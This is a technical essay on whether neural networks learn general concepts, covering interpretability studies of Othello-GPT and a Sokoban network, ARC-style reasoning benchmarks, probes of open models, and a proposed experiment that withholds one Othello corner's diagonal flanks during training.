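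If, for example, the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a perfect circle, neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday would be about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between those two days would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the network's answers change in a natural order, and the activations they found followed the curve.

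Other work suggests that the damage depends on how sharply the representation bends. *Curveball Steering (2026)* tested straight edits on artificial curved surfaces. The edits worked at low curvature but failed badly once the curvature passed a certain point, and stronger edits did more harm. *The Shape of Beliefs (2026)* reports a milder distortion in a language model whose predictions followed a bell curve. A straight edit meant to shift the centre of the bell curve from 300 towards 700 had made the curve much too wide by the time the centre reached 500, while an edit along the fitted surface largely kept the curve's shape.

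Straight edits may work so well in Othello because a square has only three states, with nothing meaningful between them. A concept that involves position or direction could be harder to edit. On the circle of days, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way from the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding the first step to Thursday would therefore give a point well outside the circle, even if the network had a single concept of "the next day". Similarly, a vector found at one corner of a board might fail at another even though the network treats both corners alike. An experimenter who sees such a failure should check whether the representation is curved and, if it is, repeat the edit along the curve before concluding that the network has no shared concept.

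## Telling one general rule from many local ones

A network could pass every probe and intervention test described so far by using hundreds of local rules, some to record who owns each disc and others to work out the legal moves from that record. To find out whether a network works this way, researchers have to examine the parts that do the computing.

Most of those parts are neurons. Each of Othello-GPT's eight layers has 2,048 of them, and each neuron computes one number from the 512 activations *x* at the current move:

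*a* = σ(**w** · *x* + *b*).

Here σ turns strongly negative numbers into roughly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The neuron then adds *a***u** to the activations that later layers receive. The weights **w** determine what the neuron responds to, and **u** determines its effect. Both are fixed after training, so a researcher can compare them with the directions that board probes have found. A blog post, *othello gpt 1* (2025), did this for a neuron in the sixth layer and found a local rule for a single flanking pattern. The neuron responds strongly when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opposing disc and F4 holds one of the player's own, and it then raises the score of F2.

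### The "bag of heuristics"

A 2024 study of Othello-GPT tentatively concluded that the whole network uses a "bag" of independent heuristics, each confined to a small part of the board. The study could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

The study's clearest example concerns who owns a disc. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, started from one position in one game, where the network rated C4 about equally likely to belong to either player after the first layer, then correctly assigned it to the opponent after the second. The note traced part of this change to a neuron that follows a rule: if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are both filled, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. "Opponent" here is relative to the player about to move, so any discs flipped by the last move are the opponent's. The rule does not need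 to check whether D4 is filled, because that central square is full from the start.

A neuron in the first layer responds to the move at A4 and activates the rule's neuron. Another first-layer neuron blocks the rule if B4 is still empty. Three attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to later ones, switch off this second neuron if B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. The note does not establish how the network checks C4.

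The rule can be wrong because it ignores the colours of the discs. A move at A4 might flip discs along row A or a diagonal but none in the column. In the 50 games examined, the neuron activated in the 44 where B4 and C4 were both occupied, and not in the six where either was empty. It was right in 37 of the 44. In the other seven, B4 or C4 or both belonged to the current player, so the neuron shifted the network's record of the board in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected all seven errors by the fifth layer. Even in the case that led to its discovery, the rule accounted for only 20–25% of the change in the network's record.

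Tracking empty squares seems to involve a more general mechanism. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, some attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have already used. Copying a token forward works in much the same way no matter which square it stands for.

### Neurons that match flanking patterns

The 2024 study also examined how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. It counted a neuron as "on" when its activation exceeded a threshold, then compared the neurons with flanking patterns on 60,000 boards. The measure was the F1 score,

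F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Precision, *P*, is how often the board contains the pattern when the neuron is on. Recall, *R*, is how often the neuron is on when the board contains the pattern. Accuracy would be misleading because most patterns are absent from most boards, so a neuron that never responded would be right nearly every time despite having zero recall. An F1 of 0.99 means about two errors, counting both misses and false alarms, for every 100 correct detections.

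The study found 610 neurons that matched, with an F1 above 0.99, a group of patterns that all permit the same move. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the board's 1,036 patterns at this threshold, and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9. The total includes 76 patterns for the central squares, and detecting them would not help the network. If it detects none of them, its neurons cover about 81% of the other 960 patterns at the higher threshold and 98% at the lower one.

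These figures show that local detectors exist, but the search was not designed to find general ones. The study kept only neurons whose patterns all permitted the same move, because some neurons are active on every board and would otherwise have counted as matching every pattern. This filter would also have removed a neuron that detected flanking anywhere on the board.

The study tested whether the neurons mattered by switching them off (ablation). In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. The effect was specific but small, perhaps because several neurons respond to the same pattern. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the matching move by an average of 15%. The study suggests that these neurons even out the probabilities, since all legal moves are equally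 likely in random games.

### Move number as a substitute for corners

Some neurons, which the study calls clock neurons, respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. Nobody can take a corner in the first few moves, and moves at the edges and corners are rarely legal until late in a random game. A clock neuron could therefore prevent many prediction errors by lowering the scores of the corner tokens early on, without using any information about the discs.

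A timing signal like this could let a transfer probe succeed even if the network had no concept of a corner. The property the corners share would be that they are usually legal late in the game, which is also true of much of the edge. The network could learn this separately for each token from how often that token appears at each stage. The study did not establish how the network uses its clock neurons.

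### Finding the rules automatically

The 2024 study compared neurons with patterns the researchers had listed in advance. Singh and colleagues instead fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree uses the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether a certain square is empty, to predict how strongly the neuron will respond. Each path to a strong response can be read as a rule. In the sixth layer, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

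A pattern with *n* opposing discs involves *n* + 2 squares, so a path of four questions through the tree can fully specify only patterns with one or two opposing discs. These make up six of the 18 patterns at each corner. The trees may find shortcuts for the others, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss long rules.

They then tested whether the neurons were specific to one pattern. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two short patterns that permit a move there, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons that matched one pattern and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other.

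| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Matching pattern, 48 outer squares | Other pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

On average, the fall was only about twice as large for the matching pattern. The abstract's figure of roughly five to ten times holds only for the outer squares and the strictest measures. The neurons favour particular directions, as expected if the network uses local rules. But even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so the network must have other ways of recognising it. The effect was weaker on the 12 squares around the centre, which Singh and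 colleagues take as a sign that those squares rely more on shared mechanisms.

The rules seem to use a single record of the board, however many rules there are. After the researchers removed the board probe's directions from the activations, a newly trained probe was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three labels.

Neurons are difficult to study because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang (2026) tried to separate these responses in a master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Zhang trained a six-layer network on six-by-six Othello, and 99.62% of its top-rated moves were legal. He then replaced the neurons in each layer with up to 8,192 artificial units, called features, trained so that only a few are active at a time. This barely changed the network's accuracy. He then fitted decision trees to the features,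 using about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game.

| Layer | Features with F1 above 0.99 | Features with F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

Zhang stresses the decline in the first column and thinks it fits the bag-of-heuristics account, with simple local rules in the early layers and computations that are harder to separate in the later ones. The second column falls and then rises again, so the later features are not beyond description, though the trees that describe them are often large. The near-perfect matches are mostly for simple facts, such as that nobody has yet played on a certain square. They reveal little about flanking, which the network probably works out in the later layers. (Zhang also cites Yuan and Søgaard as evidence for local heuristics, but they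 concluded that their models learn the board's layout.)

One feature in the third layer detects the end of the game, but its description includes corners because they were in Zhang's list of descriptions. Its tree combines "all four corners occupied" with three full edges and has an F1 of 0.993. In the game that Zhang examined, the feature became active only at the last move, when the board was almost full.

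Zhang also altered features to see whether the predictions changed. In one test, he replaced the feature for "the last move was on square 32" with the one for square 18. The probability of a move that would have been legal after 18 but not after 32 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All six of his tests used the same game, so they show that certain features can affect the output, but not how reliably.

### Must a general rule look general?

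Several replies to the 2024 study accept its measurements but question whether local rules are a sign of poor understanding. Othello-GPT can't replay a game move by move. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them beforehand, and that depends on earlier flips. A game can have 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. The network therefore can't finish working out one position and then use the result to work out the next. It has to combine partial evidence instead, and rules that are usually right and corrected later are a reasonable way to do that.

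This reply explains the A4 rule well, but not the flanking detectors. Once the network has a board record, it can check every line from every square at the same time without information about the order of the moves.

A different reply, which does apply to the detectors, is that any rule carried out in parallel will look like many local checks. A programmer could write the flanking rule as a short loop over squares and directions. On a machine that ran every step at once, the loop would become hundreds of separate checks, and someone looking only at the circuit might not guess that it came from a short program. Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if a short program can generate all of them. By analogy, a bag of heuristics with a short enough description might count as one algorithm.

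The transformer's design also requires some repetition. All 60 scores come from the same 512 activations at the latest move, and a neuron adds the same vector **u** every time it responds. A neuron that responded to flanking anywhere on the board could not by itself indicate which square had become legal. Even with a general rule, the network would need some way of applying it to each square, and separate neurons may be the simplest. Othello-GPT's fifth to seventh layers contain 6,144 neurons, more than six for every usable pattern, so the network doesn't have to use them sparingly. The 2024 study suggested training smaller networks for this reason.

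These replies make it plausible that a general rule would look like a bag of heuristics, but they are not evidence that Othello-GPT has a general rule. The flanking rule is the same everywhere on the board, so one short description will fit any complete set of accurate detectors, even if the network learned each detector separately.

The network's mistakes could be more informative, because the rules of Othello do not determine them. A4 is one of eight equivalent squares. The counterpart of its rule at A5 would check B5 and C5, and the counterpart at D1 would check D2 and D3. If training had produced one rule and copied it, all eight versions should exist and make mistakes in mirror-image positions, whereas if the rules were unrelated, some might be missing or check different squares. The companion note examined only A4. A component that all eight rules used would be even stronger evidence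 of one general rule, especially if altering it changed all eight in the same way.

### A network with sharing built in

In Sokoban, researchers have examined a network that certainly applies one rule in many places. It has the same design as the one in which Bush and colleagues redirected plans. Its main operation is convolution, which computes a new value for each square from the three-by-three block around it:

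*y*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *k*(*p*, *q*) *x*(*i* + *p*, *j* + *q*),

where *p* and *q* each run from −1 to 1. The nine weights *k*, called a kernel, do not depend on the square (*i*, *j*). Whatever the network learns about pushing a box in one part of the level therefore applies everywhere else.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 20 of the network's 96 channels represent the future movements of boxes. Each channel is a grid with one number per square, and a high value in a "right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right when it reaches that square. Some kernels extend a route one square at a time in either direction, which produces the two-way growth that Bush and colleagues observed. Others let the route turn. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which makes room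 for another route.

The rule also works on levels larger than any in training, though imperfectly. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network on ten-by-ten levels with four boxes. Its final stage accepts only that size, so they replaced it with probes that read the next action from the grid. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger in both dimensions (13%) and 38 of 203 larger in one (19%). It solved only 221 of the 486 levels in the same collections that were no larger than its training levels (45%), so size does not explain all the failures on the larger ones.

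On simple zigzag levels, the network succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much extra time it had. The later paper explains that it failed because the values that represent a route fade as the route gets longer. Multiplying the weights of certain kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and another level enlarged to 40 by 40. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the network getting stuck in a loop at that value. The unaltered network applied the same rule on every square and still failed, because training had made the weights only as strong as small levels required. A network that failed on Mitchell's ten-by-ten Othello board might likewise have a general rule that was badly calibrated for the new size.

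Convolution applies the same rules at every square, but it doesn't make a network use the same rules in every direction. Sokoban's rules are the same in all four directions, so one general rule would have been enough, but the network learned four similar ones. It has separate channels for moving boxes in each direction: three for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The kernels that extend routes have much the same form in every direction but differ in strength, and when two routes were equally good, the network chose down over right. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four networks trained from other seeds.

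### Whether training discovers sharing

The Sokoban network's designers chose convolution, which applies the same weights to every square, so the network's use of one rule everywhere is weak evidence that training discovers such rules. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes weight sharing as a way to build a symmetry into a network by hand. It cites a 2021 result that, on some tasks, networks without this structure need quadratically more training examples than convolutional ones. Othello-GPT uses the same weights for every move in the list, but nothing in its design makes it treat two squares alike.

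Training can produce something similar without such help. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) trained networks in which every neuron initially received the whole image. Local structure in the images caused the neurons to respond to small patches that together covered the image, and their weights matched the kernels of a convolutional network trained on the same task. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) considers networks whose neurons each receive only one patch and have their own weights. Showing such a network many shifted copies of each image can make the neurons' weights nearly the same, because each neuron then learns from the same examples. This may take a large number of copies, so the paper proposes an extra training phase that evens out the weights instead.

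A network can separately learn nearly identical rules for different places if it sees enough of the same examples at each. Othello-GPT's 20 million random training games provide enough examples at all four corners, so mirror-image rules there would not show that learning about one corner helped the network with another. Mirror-image rules would be much better evidence of this if the training games had left out certain patterns at one corner and the network had still developed detectors for them there.

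## Testing large models whose training data are unknown

Nobody outside the developer of a commercial language model can confirm that a situation was missing from its training data. Outsiders can't inspect the data, and they can't afford to retrain the model without the situation, as researchers do with small networks. Even the developer would struggle to be sure, because one situation can appear in many forms. A chance to take a corner in Othello might appear in the training text as a list of moves, a diagram or a paragraph of advice for beginners.

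Outsiders therefore rely on weaker evidence. They can write new tasks and keep them private, ask a model to state its rule along with its answer, or probe the activations of models whose parameters are public.

### New tasks kept private

The best-known private tasks come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet proposed in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*). ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of such puzzles, all of which people can solve without training. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

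The next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions, so a player must explore, work out the goal and plan. People solved all 135 games, while the best score by a leading model was 0.50% at the release in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September.

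That 62.7% came from the Standard harness, the software that connects any company's model to the games. Under it, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9%, and 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large.

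A model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the concept. Astra's two scores came from the same model playing the same type of game, so the lower score reflects how much information Astra could carry from one turn to the next more than which concepts it had.

A high score on hidden tasks can be misleading, because the tasks may resemble public ones that the model trained on. ARC Prize argues that a hidden set of games prevents memorisation. This is fair for the hidden games themselves if they stay hidden, although testing a commercial model normally means sending them to its developer's servers. Developers can still train on the public tasks, and *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained on tasks from the first ARC set. A private set written by the same designers in the same format may then be closer to a random split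 than to a test that holds out a whole kind of situation.

A high score also doesn't identify the concept a model used, just as the mouse's success in training didn't show whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner. Astra's notes record objects, positions and planned moves in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it clearly wasn't winning by blind trial and error. But many of the notes concern particular coordinates and controls, so they are better evidence of a compact model of one game than of a concept that carries over to others.

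### Asking for the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues in Melanie Mitchell's group asked three models to solve ConceptARC tasks, giving both the finished grid and a rule in words. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC, with 480 test grids covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models received each task either as text, with the numbers 0 to 9 standing for colours, or as images.

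The researchers then sorted the rules by hand as intended, shortcut or wrong. An intended rule used the abstraction the designers had in mind, a shortcut fitted all the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule did not fit them. The last three columns of the table show shares of the correct answers only. The models could run Python code in all these tests.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Shortcut | Wrong rule |
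|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The percentages for Gemini and Claude on images are based on only about 30 correct grids each. For people, another 18.8% of the rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If those are left out, 91% of people's correct answers came with the intended rule.

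Many shortcuts used the colour numbers, which are arbitrary. In one task the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. The rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

Such failures were common. Based on the published percentages, o3 stated the intended rule for about 275 of the text grids and got 96% of them right, but it stated a shortcut for about 137 and got only 55% of those right. Gemini's figures are almost the same. Whether a model states the intended rule or a shortcut therefore predicts how likely it is to get a new grid right, even though both kinds of rule fit every example it saw.

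With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid (40.0% versus 29.2% for o3). The models often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object, so scoring only the grids would have underestimated their grasp of the rules.

The sorting depends on judgement, and some decisions are debatable. One of Gemini's rules for "inside and outside" changed the colour of any cell that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but being connected to the edge is close to a mathematical definition of being outside. A model might similarly describe a corner as a square with exactly two neighbours along its row and column. This is true of every corner on any rectangular board with at least two rows and two columns, so calling it a shortcut would penalise the model for describing corners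 differently from people.

### Whether a stated rule is the one the model used

A model could find an answer one way and then state a different rule that sounds plausible. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model gave with it, and over 90% did for every model and format. When the grid is correct, a match is only weak evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because the intended rule and a successful shortcut produce the same grid.

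Wrong answers are more informative. In the text format, o3 stated a shortcut as its rule for about 61 of its wrong grids. Its stated rule failed to match its grid in only about 2% of cases (nine or so at most), so more than 50 of these wrong grids must have followed the stated shortcut. If o3 had used the intended concept and made up the shortcut afterwards, most of those grids should have been correct. This is good evidence that o3 usually used the shortcuts it stated, but it doesn't establish that o3 usually used the intended rules when it stated those.

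The rules also varied between runs. The researchers gave each model the same 48 test grids three times, and its rule fell in the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids. A single answer is therefore not enough to conclude whether a model has the concept.

### Newer models

The researchers did not sort the rules that newer models produced, but they ran a small test of whether GPT-5.2 relies on the digits that stand for colours. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which leaves every puzzle unchanged. In two runs on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% and from 80.8% to 67.1%. It also fell on ARC-AGI-2. A model that relied only on shapes and positions should have done about equally well with digits or symbols, unless it had trouble reading the symbols. Anyone can run this kind of test without knowing what was in the training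 data.

PotARCin tests whether newer models can use one rule in several ways. A model must write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in the ordinary format, but passed all five tests on only 38% to 58% of them. On 50 new tasks written for the study, none of the five models evaluated passed every test on more than 8% of the tasks.

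Much of that drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. The study measured this on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it tried the five different uses once each, and in 20.2% when it tried a single use five times. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from general unreliability, and a smaller share from rules that the model could use in one way but not another.

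Beger, Yi and Mitchell report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21.1% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. But a correct program will disagree with a wrong answer almost by definition. The model also took each test in a fresh conversation, without its program, so it had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one. Still, the result shows that many mistakes did not come from consistently applying one wrong rule.

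*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) tested reliability more directly with 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had learned each task's rule either completely or not at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of tasks. If it had solved each grid independently with the same probability, it would have done so in about 1%. The actual figure lies between the two, which is what we would expect if the model had learned partial rules that work on some grids and not others. Occasional mistakes in applying a known rule could also explain part of the result, because a model that knows the rule but miscopies one grid in 20 would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

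### Probing open models

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for shared concepts in Qwen's activations. They recorded the activations after the third example of each task and averaged them over eight different sets of examples. Then they measured how often two tasks with the same label had more similar activations than two tasks with different labels. Chance level on this measure is 50%.

The result was highest, 73.4%, when the label was the action, such as recolouring or moving an object. At the same layer, it was 64.5% for the 16 concepts and 57.7% for the property that selects which objects to change. Some of the grouping by action could come from how the grids look, but the result fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared visually similar tasks. A baseline that used measurements of the grids instead of activations reached about 60%. The network therefore seems to represent "recolour"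 across many different tasks. The evidence was weakest for selecting properties, and "in the corner" would be one of these. Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their results don't show whether the model uses this grouping.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) probed a version of Llama 3.2 for spatial relations. Its sentences used 61 objects and six relations, as in "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, and nonlinear ones did no better. However, each sentence states its relation with a word or phrase such as "above", so a probe could succeed by detecting that wording. The sentences also combined ordinary words in new ways without describing unfamiliar spatial arrangements.

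The researchers then tested whether the activations for two relations add up to those for the combined relation. They added the average activations for "above" and "left" and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and left". A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For four such diagonals, the mean similarity was 0.40 in the full activations and 0.99 after the researchers reduced them to the few dimensions in which the relations varied most. Those dimensions are only a small part of what the network represents. Even within them, a network whose activations only recorded which words were in the text would give a similar result, because the combined phrase contains both words. A better test would use sentences from which the relation must be inferred. For example, if the cup is above the table and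 the lamp is above the cup, researchers could use a probe to look for the relation between the lamp and the table, which no sentence states.

A 2026 study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on layouts instead of sentences about them. The model received a maze as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting them did not significantly change the model's performance. As with tic-tac-toe, though, only comparing matching pairs could show that it treats mirror images alike.

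The researchers trained a probe to identify what was on a square of the maze from the model's activations and the square's row and column. On mazes the probe had not been trained on, a two-layer probe was right about 70% of the time and a linear one about 39%. The two-layer probe usually placed the player and the goal on or near their true squares but rarely found the walls. The researchers suggest that the model may represent the maze in a nonlinear form.

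The design of the linear probe could explain the gap by itself. If it received the same inputs as the two-layer probe, its score for label *c* at row *i* and column *j* has the form

**a**꜀ · *x* + *b*꜀(*i*, *j*),

where *x* stands for the activations. The first part is the same for every square, and the second is the same for every maze of a given size. A new maze can therefore raise the score for "goal" on all squares together, but it can't move the goal from one square to another. The probe would fail even if the network kept a perfect linear record of each square.

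A fairer linear probe would, like the shared Othello probe of Lee and colleagues, multiply the activations by the position instead of adding the two. The two-layer probe also needs the usual comparison with an untrained copy of the model, because the prompt contains the whole maze.

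## A complete test for corners in Othello, worked through

No published study appears to have withheld the flanking patterns at one corner from an Othello network. *MetaOthello* changed the rules and scrambled the tokens, but for the whole board at once. The nearest precedent is *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, which withheld whole groups of mirror-image tic-tac-toe boards from language models during training. The models chose corresponding moves on boards from the same group 57.7% of the time in the withheld groups and 56.7% in the groups they had trained on. They barely used the symmetry even where they had seen every version of a board. Because the study withheld all the mirror images of a board together, it could not test whether learning about one place on the board helps at another.

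*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which studied language models that evaluate chess positions, gives a similar reason to expect failure. It suggests, though only as an interpretation of its results, that the models learned one function for boards written in the usual way and a less accurate one for transformed boards.

The proposed experiment would train Othello-GPT from scratch on random games that lack certain patterns at one corner, H8, but contain their mirror images at the other three.

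### What to withhold

H8 has 18 flanking patterns. The experiment withholds the six on the diagonal, which run inward from G7, and keeps the 12 along row H and column 8.

Removing H8 from the games altogether would be simpler, but a failure would then mean nothing. At each step, training lowers a token's score in proportion to

*p* − *y*,

where *p* is the probability the network gave the token and *y* is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never comes next, *y* is always 0, so every step pushes its score down. The network would learn never to predict H8, whatever the board looked like. The list of numbers that stands for H8 in the input would also keep its random starting values. With 12 patterns left in place, the network still learns when H8 is legal along an edge and what a disc there does. It also sees plenty of flanks along the same diagonal, made by moves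 at A1 and at the squares in between.

The experimenter must not add rotated or reflected games to the data. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) did this to enlarge its training sets. Here it would turn flanks at A1 into flanks at H8, restoring the flanks that the experiment removed.

### How careless filtering teaches the wrong rule

Deleting only the games in which a player took H8 with a diagonal flank would ruin the experiment, because random players leave most legal moves unplayed. Suppose a player has ten legal moves, and H8 is one of them only because of its diagonal. The player takes H8 in one game out of ten, and the filter deletes that game but keeps the other nine. The training data would then contain many positions where H8 is legal only because of its diagonal, and H8 would never be the next move.

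Because Othello-GPT learns from players' moves, its best prediction in this position is now one ninth for each of the other nine moves and zero for H8. A network that still gave each of the ten moves 10% would have an average loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303, while one that excluded H8 would have ln 9 ≈ 2.197. Training would therefore favour an exception at H8 even in a network that already had a perfect general rule.

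The false evidence also accumulates within a game. If the flank stays available for three of the player's turns, with ten legal moves each time, 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the games pass the filter, and each contains three positions that count against H8.

Mészáros and colleagues did not have this problem when they removed chess boards from their training data. Each of their examples was a single board with its best move, so deleting the example removed both. A model trained on lists of Othello moves learns to predict the next move from every position, including those in which nobody took the corner.

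### Dropping games or masking the loss

The test withholds every position in which H8 is empty and the player to move could flank discs diagonally by playing there, even if a flank along an edge also makes the move legal. One way to do this is to drop every game that contains such a position, so the network gets no evidence about whether a diagonal flank makes a move at H8 legal.

The filter could remove a great many games. Suppose discs fill G7 and F6 while H8 is empty. The central squares E5 and D4 are always full, so at least four discs run in an unbroken line inward from G7. Unless all the discs in that line are the same colour, one player has a diagonal flank at H8, and the filter drops the game if it is that player's turn. It would probably drop most games in which G7 fills long before H8. A simulation would give the exact share before training began.

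Dropping games also distorts the ones that remain, because it selects them by what happened later. Say the filter removes 80% of the games that continue with G7 from some position, but only 20% of those that continue with any of nine other moves. G7's share of the next moves falls from 10% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 2.7%.

The network would learn that G7 is an unlikely move, although it is as legal as the rest.

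The other remedy keeps the games but excludes predictions made in the withheld situation from the loss. This avoids the distortion but leaves indirect evidence in later moves. When a player takes H8 along the diagonal, the flanked discs change colour, which affects which moves are legal afterwards. The network could therefore learn from these games what a diagonal flank at H8 does, without generalising from the other corners.

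The evidence is weaker than in Gray's cellular automaton, where the network's wrong predictions became part of its next input. Othello-GPT always receives the moves the players made, so a wrong prediction about H8 doesn't affect its later inputs. A success would still be ambiguous.

Combining the two ideas works better than either. In the withheld situation, the experimenter leaves H8 out when turning the scores *z* into probabilities:

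*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *j* runs over every token except H8.

The network still learns which other moves are legal there, but its score for H8 can be anything. If a player takes H8 from such a position, the training game ends at that point, so the network is never trained on H8 flipping a diagonal. Cutting the game short doesn't distort the earlier moves, since each earlier position keeps the move the random player chose. Training a second set of networks with the loss masked but the games left whole would show how much networks can learn about those flips from the later moves.

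The remaining data don't determine whether a diagonal flank makes H8 legal. A network could fit every example with the rule that H8 is legal only for flanks along the edges. The reason to expect diagonal flanks to work there too is that they work at every other square with room for them, so this tests whether the network shares rules across squares.

### An exact twin for H8

The same rules apply to all four corners, but the starting position divides them into two pairs, A1 with H8 and A8 with H1. Each long diagonal begins with two discs of the same colour in the centre, black on one diagonal and white on the other. A half-turn of the board or a reflection across either long diagonal keeps these colours in place. Each of these symmetries either swaps the two corners in a pair or leaves them where they are. Quarter-turns and the other two reflections swap the colours. Since Black always moves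 first, they don't turn legal games into legal games. For example, a quarter-turn changes the opening C5 into E6, which is not one of the four possible first moves.

A half-turn therefore changes any random game into another that is exactly as likely, with A1 in the place of H8, so A1 is the right corner to compare with H8. A8 and H1 are only approximate matches because they may fill at slightly different times or rates. To check that the result does not depend on the colours in the centre, half the runs should withhold the diagonal at A8 instead and compare A8 with H1.

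The experimenter also has to keep to one of the two starting positions found in the sources, because a legal first move from one is illegal from the other. Rose (2005), a former world champion, puts the black discs on D5 and E4 in the strategy guide *Othello*. The openings that Li and colleagues list fit the reverse arrangement, with black on D4 and E5.

### The test boards

The test uses new random games, stopped at positions where H8 is legal only because of its diagonal. The usual measure, whether the network's top choice is legal, would miss a failure almost completely. A network that had no idea about H8's diagonal would simply choose one of the other legal moves. A better score is

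*R* = *n* × *p*(H8),

where *n* is the number of legal moves. It is 1 when H8 gets its equal share and 0 when H8 gets nothing.

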